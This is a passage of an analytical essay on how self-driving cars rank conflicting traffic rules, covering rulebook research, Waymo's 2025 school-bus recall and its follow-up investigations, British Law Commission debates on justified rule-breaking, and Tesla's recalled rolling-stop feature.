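The tolerance has to be a fixed level, because treating two trajectories as tied whenever they are nearly equal can send the planner in a circle. Suppose trajectory A keeps the car still and delays the ambulance by 20 seconds, B rolls the car forward 0.6 metres and delays the ambulance by 10 seconds, and C rolls it forward 1.2 metres with no delay. If differences of up to a metre count as ties, B beats A and C beats B, because each shortens the delay. But A beats C, because they differ by more than a metre and A breaks the bus rule less. With a fixed tolerance of one metre, A and B both score zero on the bus rule and C scores 0.2, so B is best because it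 delays the ambulance less than A. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed tolerances never produce such a circle.

Choosing the tolerance is harder. In the paper's worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, and the square of the impact speed measures how badly the car breaks it. Staying in lane comes second, and traffic flow and comfort come below that. The probabilities are invented, but they realistically assume that some pedestrians will step out if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way.

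| Trajectory | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed squared | Lower rules broken | Best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | None | A 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow | Only the worst impact counts, and the tolerance is between 175 and 225 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort | A 0.1% chance is too high, and so is leaving the lane by 1 m |
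| Hold speed and move 1 m out of lane | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping | A 0.1% chance is too high, but leaving the lane by 1 m is acceptable |

The rules are in the same order in every row, but any of the four trajectories can rank first, depending on the tolerances. (For gentle slowing to rank first, the lane tolerance must also be less than a metre, or moving out of the lane would rank higher.) Tolerances therefore bring back the arbitrary numbers that strict priority seemed to have removed.

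They also reduce safety. At a 0.1% chance of a collision, a fleet that passed 10,000 such groups of pedestrians would expect to hit someone ten times. Once a trajectory is within the tolerance, the planner stops minimizing the risk, so it may accept the maximum allowed risk to save a second.

Tolerances make strict priority easier to compute. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a search that starts with the top rule and keeps every option within its tolerance or, if there are none, the options that exceed it by the least. It then does the same for the next rule, using only the options that remain. The search can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. That guarantee depends on knowing in advance how sharply the risk can change when the car's behaviour changes slightly, which would be hard to establish for a child near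 a kerb.

### What a rulebook is

Both of these papers build on a more general idea. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. There, a rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a score for how badly it violates the rule, from zero for full compliance upwards. A course of events includes both the car's own trajectory and what other road users do.

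The function that scores violations of a rule has to be useful even when the car breaks the rule. If a speed limit rule scored 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that had to speed would have no reason to speed only briefly. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. No outcome is ruled out as impossible, so the car can choose the least bad trajectory when all of them are bad.

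A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order, a ranking that need not rank every pair. It has to be transitive: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules can stand in one of three relations:

- They are comparable if one outranks the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals.
- They are equivalent if they have the same rank. Wongpiromsarn's example is staying on the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane.
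- They are incomparable if the rulebook does not rank them against each other, as might be the case for the safety of property and the safety of animals.

The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. When the rulebook puts all its rules in a single order, with no ties, this is the alphabetical comparison described earlier.

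In one of the paper's examples, a stationary vehicle blocks a car's lane, and the car has four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the vehicle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: continue up to the vehicle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: cross the line to pass | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
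| d: cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook puts "do not get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectory a ranks below the other three because it breaks the top rule. Trajectory c ranks above d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Trajectories b and c are incomparable because they tie on the top rule, b is worse on clearance, and c is worse on lane keeping.

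If the engineers rank lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If they rank clearance higher, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran the planner of nuTonomy's research car with both rankings. The car stayed in its lane under the first and crossed the line under the second.

### Changing a rulebook without undoing it

Both new orders keep every ranking from the original rulebook, so a is still last and c still ranks above d. Censi and colleagues prove that under three kinds of change to a rulebook, a trajectory that was strictly better than another always stays better.

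The change in the example is priority refinement, which adds a ranking between rules that had none. A second change, aggregation, merges rules of the same rank into one, for instance by adding them with positive weights. A rulebook can therefore still use weights, but only to trade off rules of the same rank. The third change, augmentation, adds a new rule below all the others. The new rule cannot reverse an earlier preference, because the higher rules take precedence.

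Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom of the rulebook can reverse earlier decisions. Suppose a rulebook contains the school bus rule but nothing about ambulances. If engineers add the duty to make way for ambulances at the bottom, a car stopped for a school bus will stand closer to the kerb but still won't pass the bus. If they add it at the top, the car will pass. New safety laws rarely belong at the bottom, so engineers will often have to make changes that the proof does not cover and retest the old decisions.

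Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook to which each region could add local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. This would preserve the international priorities only if every international rule outranked every local one. The international rulebook therefore could not include passenger comfort, because comfort should not outrank driving on the correct side of the road.

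### Relaxing the lowest rules first

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) turns a rulebook, which only ranks trajectories, into steering and acceleration commands. The method first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again, keeping any breaches as small as possible. If that fails too, it restores the lowest group and relaxes the next one up, then relaxes both, and so on. The method never relaxes the car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking.

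The method enforces the remaining rules with control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that restrict steering and acceleration so that the car never violates them. The computer solves a small optimisation problem at each moment, which usually took less than 0.01 seconds. The number of combinations may be a bigger obstacle, because three groups of rules can be relaxed in eight ways, counting the option of relaxing none, and twelve groups can be relaxed in 4,096.

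The researchers tested the method with eight rules in three simulated scenes. They also drew a trajectory by hand for each scene and rejected it if the method could find a better one. Scores run from 0 for compliance to 1 for the worst violation, and the table omits rules with a score of 0.

| Scene | Hand-drawn trajectory | Better trajectory found |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle, parked vehicle, pedestrian | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
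| Moving vehicle, two parked vehicles, two pedestrians | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, clearance from moving vehicles 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| Moving vehicle, parked vehicle, two pedestrians, one just out of the parked vehicle | Lane keeping 0.025, clearance from moving vehicles 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

The last row shows the fault of strict priority. The new trajectory is slightly worse on lane keeping and far worse on minimum speed, but it ranks higher because it removes a breach of 0.01 on a higher-priority rule. Xiao and colleagues recognise that their test can reject a trajectory for a trivial difference, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass".

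A second problem appeared in the same scene when the method relaxed only the minimum speed and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under the researchers' ranking, which put lane keeping above minimum speed. But they thought stopping might be undesirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and found a trajectory around the vehicle. A car on the road would have no researcher to make that change, so it would wait until the parked vehicle left.

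### Who should set the order

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They considered only the top place, human safety, beyond dispute. They argued that national and global regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and that manufacturers could settle the rest.

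One of their experiments gives a reason not to let manufacturers choose how the rules are ranked. Two simulated vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, making a collision unavoidable. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. A company that pays for the crashes its cars cause has a financial reason to prefer the second ranking.

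The ranking of rules could also come from public opinion. The 19 rules in the ScenicRules benchmark can be ordered in more than 10^35 ways, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. They compared five of the groups with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. The rulebook agreed with the majority in about 81% of pairs. That is close to what one could hope for, since the typical person agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

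When the researchers chose the best order separately for each scene, agreement rose to about 86%. Some of that gain is expected, because an order chosen to fit one scene's answers will fit them better. But they also found a plausible reason to vary the order. When pedestrians came close to the car, the standard order favoured an evasive manoeuvre, while most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The researchers also propose that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road. On the narrow street, the ambulance and the car in front of it would then follow different orders.

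These results show how people prefer a car to drive when they compare trajectories, which is useful evidence about comfort or courtesy. They are weaker evidence about how to rank a child's safety against an ambulance patient's, because the majority may be wrong and the people most affected may be few.

Researchers also differ in how they treat incomparable rules. Censi and colleagues regard them as a strength, because a specification shouldn't include rankings that nobody needs. Xiao and colleagues exclude them, because their method requires an order in which to relax the rules. Wongpiromsarn allows them in the rulebook but completes the ranking before the search begins, which is always possible without contradicting the original ranking.

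That last guarantee does not determine which path the car takes, because both completed orders in the example of the stationary vehicle are consistent with the original rulebook but send the car along different paths. A public rulebook can leave two rules unranked to acknowledge that the public has not decided between them, but an engineer still has to rank them for the car, because its planner must choose a path within a fraction of a second.

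If regulators didn't rank the school bus rule against the ambulance rule, one company's cars might wait on the narrow street while another's drove past the bus. Regulators could at least require each company to disclose the rankings it added. Companies would have these on file, since their planning software could not run without them.

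## What went wrong between Waymo's cars and school buses

In 2025, Waymo's software had to account for both staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of other vehicles' way. For some weeks that autumn, Waymo cars moved out of the way when they should have stayed stopped for the bus.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver on board came out of a side street in Atlanta at a right angle to a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes the incident in the notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Its crossing control arm, a bar on the front bumper that keeps children from walking close in front of the bus, was also out. The car stopped on the bus's right side, where students were getting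 off. It then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus, turned left again and drove down the road past the stop arm.

NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened its investigation on 17 October. It had only one incident on file, but it thought there had very likely been others before it because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

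The definitions suggested earlier for the Texas law also have a gap when a car comes from the side street. They treat a car as approaching until it is level with the bus, but "level" has no clear meaning for a car that arrives at a right angle.

### The defect Waymo reported

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS.

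Waymo had designed the ADS to avoid impeding priority vehicles, among which it counted public buses and school buses. In ordinary traffic this is useful, since a car that blocks a bus should usually move. The feature had existed for some time without making cars pass stopped school buses. Then, on 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. The release was in wide use by mid-September, and it led to the following sequence:

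1. The car stopped or slowed for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The ADS wrongly concluded that the car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car moved forward to get out of the way.
4. It passed the bus while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Unlike the ambulance on the narrow street, a school bus loading children isn't trying to get past anyone, so the duty to stop and the duty to get out of the way didn't really conflict. Waymo does not describe the faulty predictions in detail, but the new method may have predicted that the bus would pull away at any moment.

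Engineers could have corrected the prediction, the priority or both. Waymo says it changed the priority, so that the ADS no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is more reliable than correcting the prediction, because predictions will sometimes be wrong again. But it helps only if the ADS detects that the signals are on.

The recall report does not explain why Waymo's validation layer, the final check on each trajectory, did not stop the cars. The layer may not have included the duty to stay stopped, or it may have made the same exception for priority vehicles.

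Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. This may be the Atlanta incident, although NHTSA says the car in Atlanta stopped first. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

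Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue the recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company announced it on 5 December. The recall put on record a fix that every affected car already had, so no car had to go back to a workshop. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

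### Austin's longer list

Lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the school year began, or 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district's videos of them run from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's count of 12 must therefore leave out at least seven of the 19, and more if some of the 12 happened in other cities.

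The dates could explain the difference. Waymo's 12 citations start on 25 September, and at 1.5 violations a week Austin would have recorded about eight before then. But the stated defect doesn't easily explain violations from late August or early September. Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which most cars did not have until mid-September. It gave 22 September as the date of the first known case. Any car that passed a bus before receiving the release would have done so for some other reason.

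Atlanta's figures raise the same doubt because they begin about three months before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases between May and 11 November. In the videos, a Waymo car crosses a double yellow line at least three times.

Some of Austin's cases may also be of a different kind. The defect affects cars that stop or slow for a school bus and then drive on too early. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin ISD, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The stop sign comparison closely fits the defect, but the defect doesn't explain a car that never slowed down.

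Austin ISD argued that the fix was failing too. Waymo had written on 5 November that it had updated its software to solve the problem, but the district recorded five more violations after that letter. (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* mentions seven more by 20 November, without a clear starting date.) In one of the five, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. The car then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. These five violations are weak evidence against the fix, though, because the last was on 14 November and some cars did not receive the update until 17 November.

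The violation of 1 December is much stronger evidence, because every affected car had already had the fix for two weeks. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the video showed students boarding a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. The car had plenty of time to recognise the signals and stop.

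In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the district's buses and parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. A session like this can show whether the cars recognise different buses and wait for them, but it is less likely to reproduce a fault that depends on surrounding traffic or a remote assistant's answer.

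By mid-January 2026, Austin's count of violations had reached 24, including five in the eight weeks since the fix was complete. Schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks, so the rate was about one violation per school week, down from 1.5 before the fix. At the old rate, Austin could have expected about eight violations, with about a 19% chance of five or fewer. The fix may have helped, but these numbers are too small to show it.

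According to Génération-NT's *Les robotaxis Waymo continuent d'ignorer les bus scolaires malgré les correctifs*, Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the failures may be connected with a move towards end-to-end learning, in which a car copies patterns of human driving instead of following explicit safety rules. This is conjecture, and the recall report attributes the failures to a change in prediction, which Waymo could have made without replacing its separate components with a single learned system.

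### A question with the wrong answer

The car on East Oltorf Street failed in a different way. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB investigators used video to reconstruct what followed. The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

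The ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone replied, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

The car stopped, waited and requested help, and it left only after a person responded that the rule did not apply. Nothing in this account suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking another vehicle. If it had not, the priority introduced in November could not have prevented the error.

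The wording of the question may have made an error more likely because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on. A "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of bus or no active signals. If the ADS had asked two separate questions, it could have compared each answer with its own camera images. The four drivers who passed as if they did not have to stop could also have misled the agent. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include what the agent could see or how long the reply took.

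A safer design would let a remote agent keep the car stopped, but a single "No" from the agent would not release the car while its cameras still detected flashing red lights. But the car would sometimes wait needlessly for a city bus, even after the agent had correctly told it to go.

Five weeks earlier, in a letter of 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the ADS or a remote agent could decide to proceed despite a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency's questions went beyond the Texas offence to include cars that passed a bus when its stop arm was only beginning to extend.

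On 14 January, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus whose route served students with special needs. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The agency intends to determine a probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. News reports in November 2026 still described the investigation as under way.

### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers at this?

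Human drivers in Austin pass school buses very often, as the other five vehicles on 12 January suggest. Hafezizadeh said the district used to have 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year. It put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and violations have since fallen to a little over 7,000 a year.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had brought the company's cars "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

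Austin's figures cannot settle this because they are counts, not rates. Human drivers commit far more violations partly because they far outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times its vehicles met a stopped school bus with its signals on.

At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.8% of 7,000. For Waymo's claim to hold in Austin, its cars must therefore have made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped school buses there. If their share was smaller, they broke the rule more often than the average driver. At one violation a week, as in the weeks after the fix, the required share falls to about 0.5%.

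In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the missing figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Peña said publicly in January that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, according to Education Week. That figure is too vague to use here because it covers every city where Waymo operates and might count buses that were simply driving along. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

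Even a fair comparison with the average driver would leave out how differently human drivers and Waymo respond to tickets. Hafezizadeh attributed the fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders, so ticketed drivers seem to learn. Under a city ordinance, the ticket goes to the vehicle's registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, the tickets cost $300 each, so 24 would come to $7,200. A human driver can respond to a ticket by waiting at the next bus, but Waymo first has to find the cause in its software, and until it does, other cars in the fleet can repeat the mistake. Once Waymo has a working fix, all its cars can have it within days.

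No collision was reported in any of these school bus incidents. In a separate event, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo noted in the recall report that its cars' pedestrian-detecting sensors kept working while the cars drove past buses. That offers some protection, but the sensors may not detect a child hidden behind the bus, and the law makes traffic stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on a driver's reactions.

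The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By late January, Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 passes between them. If every pass had carried a 5% chance of hitting someone, there would still have been an 18% chance of no collisions. The real risk per pass is probably much lower than 5%, but 33 passes are too few to show that.

### The request to stay off the road

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD also demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This ban would be much simpler for a machine to follow than the school bus law because it depends only on the clock and the school calendar. A camera wouldn't have to detect anything in bad light, and a remote agent wouldn't have to interpret the scene. The district could check compliance by looking for Waymo cars on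 the streets during those hours. The ban would narrow the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a company designs its ADS to drive.

The rule is also blunt, because Waymo's cars would have to avoid even streets where no school bus stops. The two periods add up to more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours.

NHTSA questioned Waymo but did not order a halt. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall.

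Waymo refused to stop. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Sneed told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", as Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Koopman, the safety researcher, accused Waymo of choosing to gamble with children's lives.

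Waymo could reasonably argue that a halt would lead to more illegal passes if its cars pass school buses less often than human drivers do and its passengers would otherwise travel in cars driven by people. But testing that argument requires comparing how often each passes a bus illegally per encounter, which Austin's figures don't allow. Waymo's confidence in its fix was also hard to justify by 5 December, when it announced the recall, because a car with the fix had passed a loading bus four days earlier. The district repeated its request in January, after further violations.

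A narrower restriction might have suited both sides better. If the district had shared its bus timetable, Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops for a few minutes around each scheduled stop time. Buses run late and routes change, so this would not have prevented every encounter, but it would have prevented many of them with much less disruption to passengers.

### The recall query

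NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026. On 6 November it opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and it announced the query on the 9th. The agency wants to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents happened after the date of the fix, according to the NHTSA filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

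NHTSA's statement is hard to reconcile with the counts that the school districts had made public:

| Latest date covered | Place | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | Atlanta | 6 since May | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 14 November 2025 | Austin | 19 since 19 August | Austin ISD |
| 14 November 2025 | Not limited to one city | 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect | Recall report |
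| Early December 2025 | Austin | 20 | Wilkins |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin | 24 | School Transportation News |
| 23 January 2026 | Austin | 23 | Education Week |
| Late January 2026 | Atlanta | 9 since May | Education Week |

Reports on the recall query, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), still used figures that were about a year old, 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. Using the higher January count for Austin, the two districts had recorded 25 incidents before the fix was complete and apparently eight afterwards. If NHTSA counted all 25, it must know of at least 18 later incidents besides those eight. Those 18 could have happened after January or in other cities. Waymo's own monitoring may have found some of them, as it found the 22 September incident that led to no citation.

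Outsiders can't check NHTSA's claim that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from a small website whose writers read the filing, reports that the filing lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the manufacturer's count and the total confidential. A majority after the fix also doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because the period after the fix may have been much longer and the cars may have driven many more miles in it.

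Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If true, this is good evidence that the cars improved. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query, and Austin has cameras on all its buses. At the January rate of about one violation a week, Waymo would have received about 20 citations in Austin alone, so luck is very unlikely to explain the lack of citations.

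But the improvement would then have come months after the November 2025 fix, which suggests that later changes were responsible. So the recall remedy could have been inadequate even if Waymo's cars now stop reliably. EcoloAuto reports that Waymo supports further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time. Waymo may have changed its cars' software many more times by the time NHTSA decides whether the November 2025 fix was good enough.

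## When safe driving means breaking a rule

Waymo's 2025 recall dealt with an ADS that wrongly prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Other exceptions to the rules are justified. Most people would want a car to pull two wheels onto an empty pavement if that were the only way to let an ambulance through, although driving on the pavement is normally an offence.

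Drivers depart from rules for three reasons, and British law has an example of each. Sometimes the statute contains an exception. Section 34(4) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets a driver go onto the pavement to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, so a driver who mounts the kerb to reach a dying person commits no offence under that section.

Sometimes a driver does break the law but has an excuse that a prosecutor or court would probably accept. In England and Wales, section 72 of the Highway Act 1835 also bans driving on the pavement, with no exception for emergencies, according to a consultation summary from the Scottish Law Commission. The driver who mounted the kerb to reach the dying person therefore broke the 1835 Act, though a prosecution is hard to imagine.

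Drivers also break some rules simply because it is customary. British police guidelines recommend a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A driver might do 33 mph there without any emergency, knowing that the police rarely fine anyone for it.

An engineer can copy a stated exception from the statute. To program an excused breach, the engineer has to predict what a prosecutor would think of it. A customary breach has no legal basis, so the engineer has only evidence of what drivers do. Recordings of human driving don't distinguish between the three, because they show that a wheel was on the kerb or that a car was over the speed limit, but not why.

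### The Law Commissions' three questions

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that propose law reforms in Britain, asked in their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018) whether a driverless car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge through pedestrians who block its way. The Scottish Law Commission later published an analysis of the responses.

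| Manoeuvre | Responses | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 (56%) |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 (52%) |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing | 124 | 46 (37%) |
| Exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance | 123 | About half |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 30, with about 60 strongly against |

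These totals don't measure public opinion, since people and organisations chose whether to respond. Poll results varied widely between groups of respondents. Of 2,201 motorists polled by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% would let a driverless car exceed the speed limit for safety and 68% would let it do so to keep traffic flowing. In a much smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% of respondents thought a driverless car should never mount the pavement.

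Most supporters of mounting the pavement argued that the car should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents focused more on the consequences. The Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, expected swerving to be the best response only extremely rarely on streets with a 30 mph limit. The car's sensors might miss people coming out of buildings, and the bump over the kerb could make the car hard to control. These are good arguments against swerving at speed, but they don't apply to a car that creeps over the kerb for an ambulance. Brake, a road safety charity, opposed all sudden manoeuvres onto the pavement but accepted slow ones to let emergency vehicles pass, if the company first showed they were safe. A bus industry body suggested a maximum speed of about 5 km/h.

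The Commissions also asked whether engineers could program a car never to swerve onto the pavement. The argument for this is that if someone runs into the road, the car should only brake, because swerving would endanger bystanders to protect the person at fault. The Commissions countered with a UN resolution under which an ADS should "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users. But a car that brakes hard is also tolerating an error, so the resolution doesn't show that a car must be able to swerve.

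Supporters of allowing some speeding wanted the car to be able to accelerate out of danger. Amey, an infrastructure company, gave the example of a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the overtaking lane. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied that an ADS should avoid such situations. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, added that the tolerance for speeding allows for old speedometers and brief human inattention, neither of which affects an ADS.

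A small difference in speed can matter more than it seems. Suppose a car going 30 mph brakes and stops just short of a child. An identical car going 35 mph that brakes equally hard from the same point would hit the child at about 18 mph (√(35² − 30²)).

Transport Canada made a better case for a tolerance, arguing that differences in speed between vehicles going the same way can contribute to collisions. That supports some flexibility on a motorway where everyone else is speeding, but much less on a street where children cross.

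The question about edging through pedestrians shocked many respondents, but it addresses a real problem. If driverless cars always stop, people may learn to walk in front of them. Charles Fox, who applies game theory to encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars, argued that a car needs a "credible threat" to make any progress. A simple version of his argument supposes that a pedestrian gains g by going first, and that the car fails to stop with probability p and then does harm h. The pedestrian has a reason to wait only if

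p·h > g

If the car always stops, p is zero and the pedestrian never waits. Fox allowed that the threat could be something other than a collision. A loud warning that bothers the pedestrian by more than g would work without risking injury, and one respondent suggested spraying water. So his argument shows that the car needs a deterrent, but the deterrent doesn't have to endanger anyone. Even a harmless deterrent would be wrong in some cases, such as the Commissions' example of people gathered round a casualty in the road.

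Many respondents wanted to leave these decisions to a person in the driving seat. That is no help to an empty taxi.

In their final report, published in January 2022, the Commissions concluded that a digital rule book could not contain a precise rule for every situation, because nobody can foresee them all, as the Scottish Law Commission explains. Rather than settle the three questions one by one, they recommended that the government establish a forum where developers, regulators and road user groups could discuss how road rules should apply to automated driving. The forum could recommend rule changes but not make them. Of 75 respondents, 71 supported the forum and none opposed it, though Mobileye maintained that a precise code was possible.

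The report's proposal on penalties may matter more. A human driver who stops in a box junction can get a £130 fine. If a self-driving car did the same, the regulator would first ask the company how and why it happened and then choose a suitable sanction, according to the Scottish Law Commission. This would let the regulator excuse a justified breach, much as a prosecutor does for a human driver.

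### Tesla's rolling stops

Many American drivers break the law by slowing down at a stop sign without quite stopping. In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function that made its cars do the same. The function was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving, which, despite its name, is a Level 2 system that a person must supervise.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

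1. The driver had enabled the function.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, an intersection where traffic from every direction must stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

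If any of these conditions failed, the car came to a complete stop. According to Motor Authority, the driver also had to choose a driving mode called "Assertive".

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles for a software update that would disable the function. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. The defect was in the function's design, since it worked as Tesla intended. NHTSA said that entering an all-way stop without stopping can increase the risk of a crash, and that federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with safety defects. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear.

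Musk had a point about the road users the car detects, because at 5.6 mph a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard stops in less than two metres. The danger comes from road users the car misses. Conditions 4 and 5 cover only what the software detects, so both can be met while a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van. A full stop gives the cameras another second or two to detect the cyclist and gives the cyclist time to see what the car is doing.

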